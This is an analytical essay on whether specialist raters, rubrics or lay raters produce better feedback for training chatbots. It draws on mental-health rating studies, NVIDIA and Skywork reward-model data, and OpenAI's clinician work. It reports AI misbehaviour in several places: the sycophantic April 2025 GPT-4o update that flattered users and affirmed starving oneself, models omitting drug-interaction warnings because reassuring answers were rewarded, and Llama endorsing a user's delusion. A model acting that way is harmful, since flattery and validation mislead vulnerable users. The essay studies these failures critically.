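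This conclusion is based on interviews with each psychiatrist after the rating. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt somebody, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B thought a safe answer had failed if it was so cold that the user closed the chat and never tried again. Expert C cared about the user's culture and circumstances, and since a chatbot can't know these, C wanted it to say plainly that it was an AI and not a professional.

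The dispute over boundaries follows from this. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because few of them contained the reminder. A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5, because A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not pretend to be therapy. Both had read the instructions correctly but disagreed about what a chatbot should do for its users, and both positions are defensible.

The psychiatrists do disagree, but some of the statistics make them look more opposed than they are. A constant difference in strictness can make Krippendorff's alpha negative, so the alpha of −0.203 on boundaries doesn't by itself show that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low, as Jafari and colleagues interpret it. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither was responding to the answers. Similarly,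 psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that psychiatrist A scored 4, but C also gave a 2 to 92% of all answers.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose disagreement between raters contributes a variance of 0.5. If the answers range from very good to very bad, with a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 0.75. If they are all fairly similar, with a variance of 0.2, the same disagreement gives an ICC of 0.29. All four models were fairly recent, so low variation in their answers may explain part of the result. The low ICC is still a problem for a developer choosing between two good answers, who needs ratings that are reliable even when the answers are similar.

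The psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.602 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm, although disagreement was marginally higher for hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. It is surprising mainly because one might expect clear safety rules to make psychiatrists agree more about suicide.

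The psychiatrists also didn't judge the eight factors separately. Their scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so they were probably giving one overall impression twice. B's scores for empathy and boundaries were nearly as closely related (0.90), whereas C's were almost unrelated (0.05). Splitting a rating into dimensions, as Coyne recommends, evidently doesn't guarantee that raters will judge each one independently.

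Jafari and colleagues' interpretation of C's harm scores is shaky. They describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but later take C's high scores on the harm factors, around 4.7, to mean that C saw the *most* harm, and present this as part of a coherent outlook. If 5 was the best score, C saw the least harm and was strict only about other things. That reading is also more plausible, since it would be odd for a psychiatrist to find nearly every answer from GPT-5 and Claude extremely harmful.

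The study's biggest limitation is its sample of only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each outlook was represented by one person, so the effect of the outlook can't be separated from the effect of the person. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so it isn't known whether C would give the same scores a month later. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have found principles to fit scores they had already given. Jafari and colleagues reasonably call their result an existence proof and ask for replication. It shows that a developer can hire three well-qualified psychiatrists, train them together and still get ratings that depend heavily on which of them did the work.

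### When the criteria are narrower

Other researchers have got much better agreement on similar material by asking more specific questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested a rubric called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. Three of six licensed clinicians rated each conversation by filling in a 30-item form, which determined a rating of best practice, suboptimal or potentially harmful on each of five dimensions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for all the ratings by Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists together.

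When the clinicians disagreed, the most common pattern was that one chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". The rubric makes this more likely because the most serious fault determines the whole rating. Suppose a chatbot is kind, asks directly about suicide and gives a crisis number. If one clinician thinks it should also have told the user to stay with somebody, that omission alone can lower the rating for guiding the user to human care from the top to the bottom.

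*K-Bench* used even more detailed items, on conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drugs. Six clinicians, some still in training, gave exactly the same answer in 89.4% of comparisons. Items that nearly every chatbot passed inflate this figure, which isn't corrected for chance. The differences between items are more informative. The clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time on items about the chatbot's clinical judgement, but only 65.7% of the time on how severe the user's suicide risk was.

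*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) shows the same pattern. Across its five codes, raters agreed most on whether the answer gave a specific resource to contact (Fleiss' kappa 0.82) and least on whether it directly recognised the risk (0.64).

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, did something similar for psychosis. Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists helped them write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people with no clinical training then applied these questions to 64 answers, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.80. In one case the user believed he could grant wishes and that green shadows were trying to kill him, and Llama advised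 him to create a protective barrier.

*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew its raters from a group of counsellors, researchers and data annotators. They answered five yes-or-no questions about replies to people in crisis and reached a kappa of 0.70.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
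| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Eight general qualities, scored 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.15 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Six licensed clinicians | Five dimensions, from 30 specific items | Alpha 0.77 |
| Vowels and colleagues | Six clinicians, some in training | Detailed items about each conversation | 89.4%, uncorrected |
| Reese and colleagues | Two people with no clinical training | Seven yes-or-no questions | Kappa 0.80 |
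| Cai and colleagues | Counsellors, researchers and data annotators | Five yes-or-no questions | Kappa 0.70 |

Better questions probably explain part of why Bentley and colleagues' clinicians agreed more than the psychiatrists did, but the studies also differ in other ways. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received feedback between batches. Jafari and colleagues warn that long training can produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and people who work at the same company may already share an outlook. The chatbots in the Spring Health study also varied more, with 31% of ratings at best practice and 24% at high potential for harm, which makes agreement easier. Nobody has yet given the same psychiatrists both kinds of form.

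Specific criteria also leave the disagreement about values in place, and whoever writes the criteria has to settle it. A and C could easily have agreed on whether an answer says that it comes from an AI, but they disagreed about how much this matters. The VERA-MH rubric classes a missing reminder as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, so clinicians using the form aren't asked to judge its importance. C would presumably object to that rating.

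Rubrics differ on whether a chatbot should give practical advice. Reese and colleagues count any practical advice beyond a referral as a fault, on the grounds that nobody has shown that chatbots can advise people with psychosis safely. Cai and colleagues give a point for practical advice such as breathing exercises. Both choices are reasonable for the patients each team had in mind. But if somebody hears voices and also wants to die, a chatbot that suggests slow breathing gains a point under Cai's rubric and loses one under Reese's.

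Reese and colleagues also mark an answer down for questioning a delusion, yet they cite guidance that encourages clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs. The two positions may be consistent, because a therapist who knows the patient may be able to do that safely when a chatbot can't. But deciding how to score such an answer takes clinical expertise, and agreement between two untrained raters (kappa of 0.80) can't show whether the decision was right.

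This suggests that a developer should spend its money on having clinicians write the rubric. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the test, says the rubric is "where clinical expertise is concentrated". Once the criteria exist, people without clinical training can apply them fairly consistently, and so can a language model, as in HealthBench. GPT-4o's ratings had an alpha of 0.81 with the consensus of Bentley and colleagues' clinicians. But the models weren't good enough to work alone, because they missed between 15% and 23% of the cases in which the clinicians saw a high potential for harm, depending on the model.

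A few clinicians who write and revise the criteria may therefore contribute more than hundreds who apply them, which would weaken the case for a vendor that sells itself mainly on the size of its network. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether chatbots followed the rubric, so the hardest question, whether users got help or felt better, remains open.

### Whose judgement of safety

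Lay raters also disagree about safety, and their backgrounds partly predict how. The main evidence comes from the DICES dataset, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023. They had an unusually large number of people rate each chatbot conversation and recorded the raters' age, gender, ethnicity and country. According to Jafari and colleagues, demographic factors systematically predicted much of the disagreement.

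In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Christopher Homan and colleagues used 252 raters and 1,340 conversations to study how raters' backgrounds affect their safety judgments. A rater's gender made more difference in some ethnic groups than in others, and South Asian and Indigenous raters were more likely to report harm. This difference doesn't show who is right, because one group may notice dangers that others miss or may just be quicker to call something unsafe.

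Charvi Rastogi and colleagues compared a diverse group of raters with trained experts in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024). They recruited 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate about 1,000 AI-generated images. These people's ratings differed substantially from those of the expert raters a developer would normally use, who are trained on a set of safety policies. The experts knew the policy but had no special knowledge of what the public finds harmful, and there is no reason to expect policy training to provide it.

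Coyne would choose experts for questions of fact and a representative group for questions the public should decide. A panel of psychiatrists can say how patients react to reminders that a chatbot is an AI, but it has no obvious right to decide how much annoyance everyone else should put up with.

The two often overlap, because a person's background can itself be a source of knowledge. Suppose an answer contains an insult that most people don't recognise. In a group of 100 raters, ten belong to the community it targets, and eight of them object. Of the other 90, 27 object for other reasons. With only 35 objections in total, the answer passes a majority vote. The ten raters from that community were the nearest thing to specialists on this question. A vendor's degree check would not have identified them, and although a representative sample included them, the majority vote overrode their objections.

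Jafari and colleagues make a similar point about mental health, where patients, carers and peer support workers know things that psychiatrists don't. They expect adding these groups would increase disagreement. They recommend that raters state their outlook before they begin, and that developers keep the ratings from each outlook separate instead of averaging them. Where raters with different outlooks disagree, as they did over suicide, the chatbot could behave more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person.

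However, a cautious chatbot that stops talking and gives out a phone number suits A better than B, who worries about the user who closes the chat. This caution is worst for people who can't afford a therapist and have nobody else to talk to. A crisis hotline can choose the outlook that fits its callers, but a general chatbot's next user could be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

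## Whether specialist feedback changes the trained model

A cardiologist's feedback benefits patients only if the model trained on it gives better answers. Testing whether it does is expensive because researchers have to train several models and find people to judge their answers. Most published studies therefore address only part of the question.

### The experiment that would isolate the effect

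For medicine, a good test would have four steps:

1. Collect several thousand pairs of model answers to medical questions, including many in which the more pleasant answer leaves out a danger.
2. Have physicians label every pair, and have trained lay raters label the same pairs under the same instructions. Spend the same amount on each group.
3. Train one reward model on each set of labels, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same main model.
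4. Ask physicians who did none of the labelling, and ordinary patients, to compare the two finished models without knowing which is which.

Using the same pairs ensures that better questions can't explain an improvement that is credited to better raters. Equal spending matters because lay labels are cheaper. If a physician costs five times as much as a lay rater, the lay group can supply five labels per pair. By the earlier arithmetic, five labels roughly make up for scattered mistakes, but not for fluent errors that mislead most lay raters. The judges have to be new because the physicians who did the labelling might favour a model that has picked up their habits.

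The developer should also train each model several times, because two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models. If new physicians prefer the physician-trained model 55% of the time, the developer would need about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is a small number for a company that buys tens of thousands of labels.

None of the studies below does all of this. The creative-writing study came close to completing the last step, since both trained writers and general readers judged its models, but those models had learned from authors' books rather than raters' feedback.

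### NVIDIA's specialist raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes in unusual detail a preference dataset made partly by specialists. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked on its 40,476 pairs of answers. One of the dataset's four parts covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

| Part | Pairs | Vendor | Requirement for raters | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
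|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | Lower than for the other parts | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | Scale AI | A degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

The prompts came from public collections of real conversations, and 17 models wrote the answers. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not a chatbot.

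NVIDIA measured the raters' agreement after removing much of the disagreement, which partly explains why it looks excellent. The researchers kept the three ratings of each pair that were closest to each other, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This is a reasonable way to clean data, but it would produce some agreement even if people rated at random. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, and keeping those three would give perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale, but it still makes the figures a poor guide to the raters' skill. Even taken at face value, the figures don't show that STEM graduates agree more than general raters.

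The General and STEM raters may not have been very different. About 57% of the General raters and 59% of the STEM raters were in the United States, and 17% of each were in the United Kingdom, so Scale AI may have recruited both groups from much the same pool. By its own earlier count, most of its US contributors had a bachelor's degree, so many of the General raters probably had one too.

NVIDIA trained reward models from the same version of Meta's Llama, each on a different part of the data. It tested them on two benchmarks made of pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. In the "hard" pairs of one benchmark, RM-Bench, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

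| Training data | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| General, STEM and Code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| NVIDIA's previous dataset | 9,125 | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |

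The comparison between General and STEM is the closest test of expertise here. The reward model trained on the STEM raters' judgements used about a quarter as many training pairs as the General model, yet scored slightly higher on RM-Bench and slightly lower on JudgeBench (by three test pairs out of 350). The raters' degrees may have made each label more useful, but the STEM raters also judged different prompts, and technical questions may be better training data whoever labels them. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, where a science degree should help most, the STEM model did no better than the General model (63.0% against 63.6%).

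A reward model trained only on the engineers' data did worse on RM-Bench's coding questions than one trained on the STEM data, and on the hard pairs it was barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA think their own instructions are the reason. They had told the engineers to look for helpful comments and good coding style as well as correctness, whereas the benchmarks test only whether the code works. The engineers may therefore have known which program worked even when they preferred the other.

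The multilingual data produced the reward model that was hardest to mislead with a long answer. When the researchers replaced a short wrong answer with a long wrong one, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, while that of the model trained on the three English parts fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. Raters' fluency in Korean or Polish would not obviously help a model on an English-language test, so something else must explain the difference. The multilingual answers were shorter, and the prompts may have been easier. Wang and colleagues also noticed that Scale AI's raters gave more emphatic verdicts than Translated's, and suspect that Scale AI may have trained them to. If so, the way a vendor trains its raters could affect a model as much as their qualifications do.

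NVIDIA then used three reward models to train a chatbot. The older one in this table comes from its previous dataset.

| Reward model | Its RM-Bench score | Chatbot's Arena Hard score | Chatbot's WildBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9% | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Older | 70.7% | 80.7 | 58.9 |

The reward model with the best score on RM-Bench produced the weakest of the three chatbots, so a higher reward-model score isn't good evidence of a better chatbot. The dataset that included feedback from STEM and Code specialists produced the best chatbot, but it was also the largest. Language models, rather than specialists or users, graded the chatbots, and if those models score long answers higher, they have the same weakness as the English reward model.

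The dataset also excludes the fields where a licence matters most. NVIDIA told raters to flag and skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, or for unsafe content, so no rater would have judged the question about the painkiller.

But NVIDIA published the data under an open licence, so other researchers could run much of the missing experiment by paying lay raters to judge the 4,918 STEM pairs again. With three raters per pair, at $1 to $10 per judgement, the labels would cost roughly $15,000 to $150,000.

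### Rubrics with and without experts

Rubrics allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the prompts the same and change only who wrote the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison at Scale AI, a vendor with an interest in finding that experts matter.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by having it write 16 answers to each prompt. A second model scored the answers, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, the strength and direction of the push is

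$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The most relevant experiment used about 3,500 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench for training and 1,000 others for testing. Reference answers stood in for expert guidance.

| What the model learned from | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Another model's overall score for each answer | 23.9% |
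| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial. It seems to have added about three or four points, but it made little difference whether the experts wrote the rubric or only supplied the reference answer. The difference was small even though the human-written rubrics had an advantage, since physicians also wrote the test criteria.

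The differences are small enough that chance could explain part of them. If scores on single conversations have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 1,000 of them has a standard error of about one point. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same set-up as in the last row scored 37.2%. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without any reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2%, only 0.6 points below the result for human-written rubrics. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can probably write better rubrics. The experiment also had no rubrics by lay people, so it can't show whether physicians' medical knowledge helped or whether any careful person could have written equally useful rubrics.

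How the researchers used the experts' work made a much larger difference. Training the model to imitate expert answers gave 20.4%, while turning reference answers into rubrics gave 35.9%. The two methods also train the model differently, so rubrics don't account for the whole gap. Still, a developer with a fixed number of physician hours may gain more from giving physicians the right task than from recruiting better ones.

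One of the paper's examples contains an error that a specialist might have caught. A chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. No such word exists, and the writer presumably meant "emulsifiers", but the machine-written rubric rewards the answer for explaining how immulcifiers work. Training on this criterion teaches the model to accept the user's mistake. A chemist would more likely have rewarded an answer that pointed it out.

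Specialists may also be better at listing mistakes to avoid. Removing the machine-written criteria about common pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that these criteria were too vague, because predicting a model's worst errors often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. A cardiologist's rule against calling the painkiller safe would be a pitfall criterion, but Gunjal and colleagues didn't separately test pitfall criteria written by specialists.

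Researchers at the investment company Vanguard tried to get more use out of a small amount of expert time. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewordings and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria.

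They had a technical reason for preferring a graded score to a pass or fail. Under the formula above, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. If the model writes eight answers and each has a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. A rubric usually gives the eight answers different scores, whether or not a specialist wrote it, so the model can still learn from the least bad one.

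To account for this, Bansal and colleagues also tested a graded score without the experts' rubric. With that score, the system's top three results included a document containing the answer for 71.94% of questions, almost exactly as often as with the original question as the search query. Adding the rubric raised the figure to between 73.62% and 74.00%, depending on the rubric's weight. With about 9,000 test questions, an improvement of about two points is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

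The content of the rubric helped, but writing it may not have required experts. Its four criteria were to keep the meaning, keep important names, be specific and write a clean query. A librarian or a language model could probably have suggested the same list. Vanguard also tested the system on general questions, not financial ones.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that trained models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on expert-written criteria and improved their results on unfamiliar tasks. This suggests that expert rubrics can work for models of these sizes, but showing that the experts were necessary would require a comparison with rubrics written by non-experts.

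### What experts add once models judge well

Because language models judge answers so cheaply, the case for specialists increasingly depends on what they know that the models don't. Early results favoured human labels. When NVIDIA trained the same Llama on its previous dataset of 9,125 pairs, all labelled by humans, the reward model scored 77.3% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.6% when trained on 80,000 pairs with a mixture of human and machine labels.

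In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI combined the two kinds of labels more carefully. People checked a small set of "gold" pairs, and language models labelled many more "silver" pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. Whenever the model got a gold pair wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label next. If the model got the pair right with 90% confidence, the system fetched only one.

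Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. Automatic checks then expanded the training set to 26 million pairs without human involvement, so people can have checked at most about 4% of it.

If the reward model scores the warm answer about the painkiller higher than the one a cardiologist chose, the system would look for similar pairs and could show her choice to the models that label them. One judgement from her, including a mistaken one, could then affect many labels, so a developer using this method has good reason to pay for a second opinion on each gold label.

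The people in this process had to check facts with a search engine, could consult leading chatbots, and had a language model run code to see whether it worked, so they didn't have to rely on their own knowledge. They remained responsible for the final verdict. Vendors usually forbid such help, but openly allowing tools may produce better labels than a ban that workers secretly break.

One of the resulting Skywork reward models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench. NVIDIA's best scores with the same type of reward model were 82.4% and 73.7%, using two separate 70-billion-parameter models. For this type, mostly machine-made labels matched labels from paid specialists. NVIDIA's reward models that write a critique before giving a score did better, reaching 84.2% and 75.1%, or 85.5% and 78.6% when NVIDIA averaged 32 attempts, but even a single attempt takes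 over a hundred times as much computing. The comparison is rough because Skywork used several hundred times as many pairs and a different starting model, and some of its material came from human raters.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that their tests confirmed the importance of human labels and of the strict checking procedure. This supports using careful people with good tools. Specialists should add most where the labelling models make the same mistake or where the facts have changed, for example because a regulator has issued a new warning about a drug.

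Another proposal is to collect feedback from the users who asked the questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) argue that users are the best experts on their own requests. They say ChatGPT already collects users' choices by occasionally showing two answers side by side. Many users click carelessly, so Cai and Li suggest identifying them by taking the two answers from models of different quality. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, a user who picks it half the time is probably guessing.

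The method could work well for tone or usefulness. It is less convincing for medicine, because somebody who asks whether a painkiller is safe usually doesn't know the answer. It also identifies users who share the majority's taste, and if the supposedly stronger model is also more flattering, users swayed by flattery will look attentive.

### Capability and alignment

A model may fail to warn a patient that a painkiller is dangerous with a blood thinner because it lacks the capability to identify the interaction. Or it may omit the warning, despite being able to identify the interaction, because raters have rewarded reassuring answers. This is a failure of alignment, meaning that the model doesn't behave as its developer intends. Honesty, appropriate refusal and resistance to flattery are all matters of alignment.

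A developer can often tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or merely omitted it by asking directly whether the two drugs interact. If the model answers correctly, the developer needs labels that penalize the omission, and a lay rater with a good rubric could provide many of them without a cardiologist. If the model answers incorrectly, specialist knowledge is much more valuable, though a reliable medical database might supply it more cheaply.

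Most of the measured gains are in capability. A reward model trained on the three English parts of NVIDIA's new dataset reached 84.5% accuracy on mathematics and 69.3% on code, up from 74.1% and 63.7% with the previous dataset. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. NVIDIA had removed unsafe requests from the new data, so the raters couldn't teach the model when to refuse. This modest fall shows that better technical judgement doesn't automatically bring better judgement about safety.

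Scale AI's experiments use HealthBench, which gives credit for both medical accuracy and good communication, so a higher total could come from either. The researchers also report better results on difficult multiple-choice science questions, which is a gain in capability. A test for flattery would need to include users who state something false and want the model to agree, like the person who asked about immulcifiers.

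### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI has published the fullest account of clinicians helping to change a widely used chatbot's behaviour. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. They came from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 clinicians, which it also worked with on HealthBench. Some wrote ideal answers, while others analysed or rated the model's answers or gave general advice. The company released the resulting update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

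OpenAI's guides defined desirable and undesirable answers, and outside mental-health and safety experts reviewed the guides. Clinicians therefore had a say in the standard as well as in the labels, although OpenAI made the final decisions.

OpenAI measured the result in three ways. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also estimated the change in real conversations since the August version of GPT-5, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The table shows the reduction in undesirable answers on each measure. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's published pass rates.

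| Area | Clinicians' ratings | OpenAI's estimate from real use | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 65% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | about 80% | 94% |

The clinicians saw a clear improvement, but a smaller one than OpenAI's other measures suggest. Their figures should if anything be larger, because they compared the October update with GPT-4o, an older model than the other measures used. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gave 100 such answers, the August model would have given at most 75. By the clinicians' figures, the updated model would give 61 for psychosis and similar symptoms and 48 for suicide, which is at most 19% and 36% fewer than the August model. This estimate is rough because OpenAI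 used different conversations for the different comparisons.

The automated tests probably overstate the gain because they check whether the model follows the same guides that OpenAI used to teach it. A model can learn to follow a guide without clinicians rating its answers as highly as the tests do.

The clinicians' ratings have their own weaknesses. OpenAI calls the graders independent, but it recruited them, and it doesn't state whether those who graded answers had also helped to write the ideal ones. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. After correcting for chance agreement, this corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half the answers were desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if 80% were. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. It also has a strong interest in the result because it faces lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health.

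Whether an answer counts as good depends on the standard used to judge it. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good answer, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new model firmly tells the user that no aircraft can do this, suggests breathing and grounding exercises, and recommends professional help. Under Reese and colleagues' rubric for psychosis, this answer would lose points for challenging the delusion and for giving practical advice. Clinicians advised both teams, so a developer can't settle which standard to use just by consulting clinicians.

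This is good evidence that OpenAI changed its model in a direction most of its clinicians approved of, and the change is more in alignment than in capability. It's much weaker evidence that the clinicians caused the improvement, because OpenAI didn't train a version without their help, and its own staff might have achieved part of the gain with the same guides.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

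OpenAI overruled some of the people best placed to warn it when it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one case in which somebody pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry and received them.

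Before OpenAI released the ChatGPT update, some expert testers had noticed that the model seemed "slightly off", Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. OpenAI released it anyway because a broader group of ordinary users had liked it, according to the journalist Franzen.

The testers' expertise was in how models behave. Franzen's summary calls them trained power users, and nothing suggests that they were clinicians. OpenAI had told them to pay attention to tone and style but hadn't explicitly asked about sycophancy, and its automated tests also missed the problem. Its only warning was therefore a vague remark, which it had to weigh against much larger numbers.

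User preference tests can give precise results and still miss how a model treats vulnerable users. If 100,000 users compare two versions and 52% prefer the new one, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points. The developer can be sure that users slightly prefer the new version, but it has learned almost nothing about how that version treats somebody with an eating disorder. When OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise dangers that emerge over time, it found no meaningful user preference in everyday chats, so a developer that relied on user preferences would have seen no reason to add them.

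It doesn't follow that OpenAI should have stopped the release as soon as a tester felt uneasy. Suppose one update in ten is seriously flawed, and testers express doubts about 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones. After a warning, the probability that the update is flawed is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.23$$

Most such warnings would be false alarms, but a 23% risk justifies a few days of further testing for a product with 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). Testers could have spent those days checking whether the model agreed with false claims and bad plans.

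OpenAI later promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. Hiring more testers from a vendor would probably not have prevented the April release unless OpenAI had also asked them about flattery and been willing to delay the launch because of their answers.
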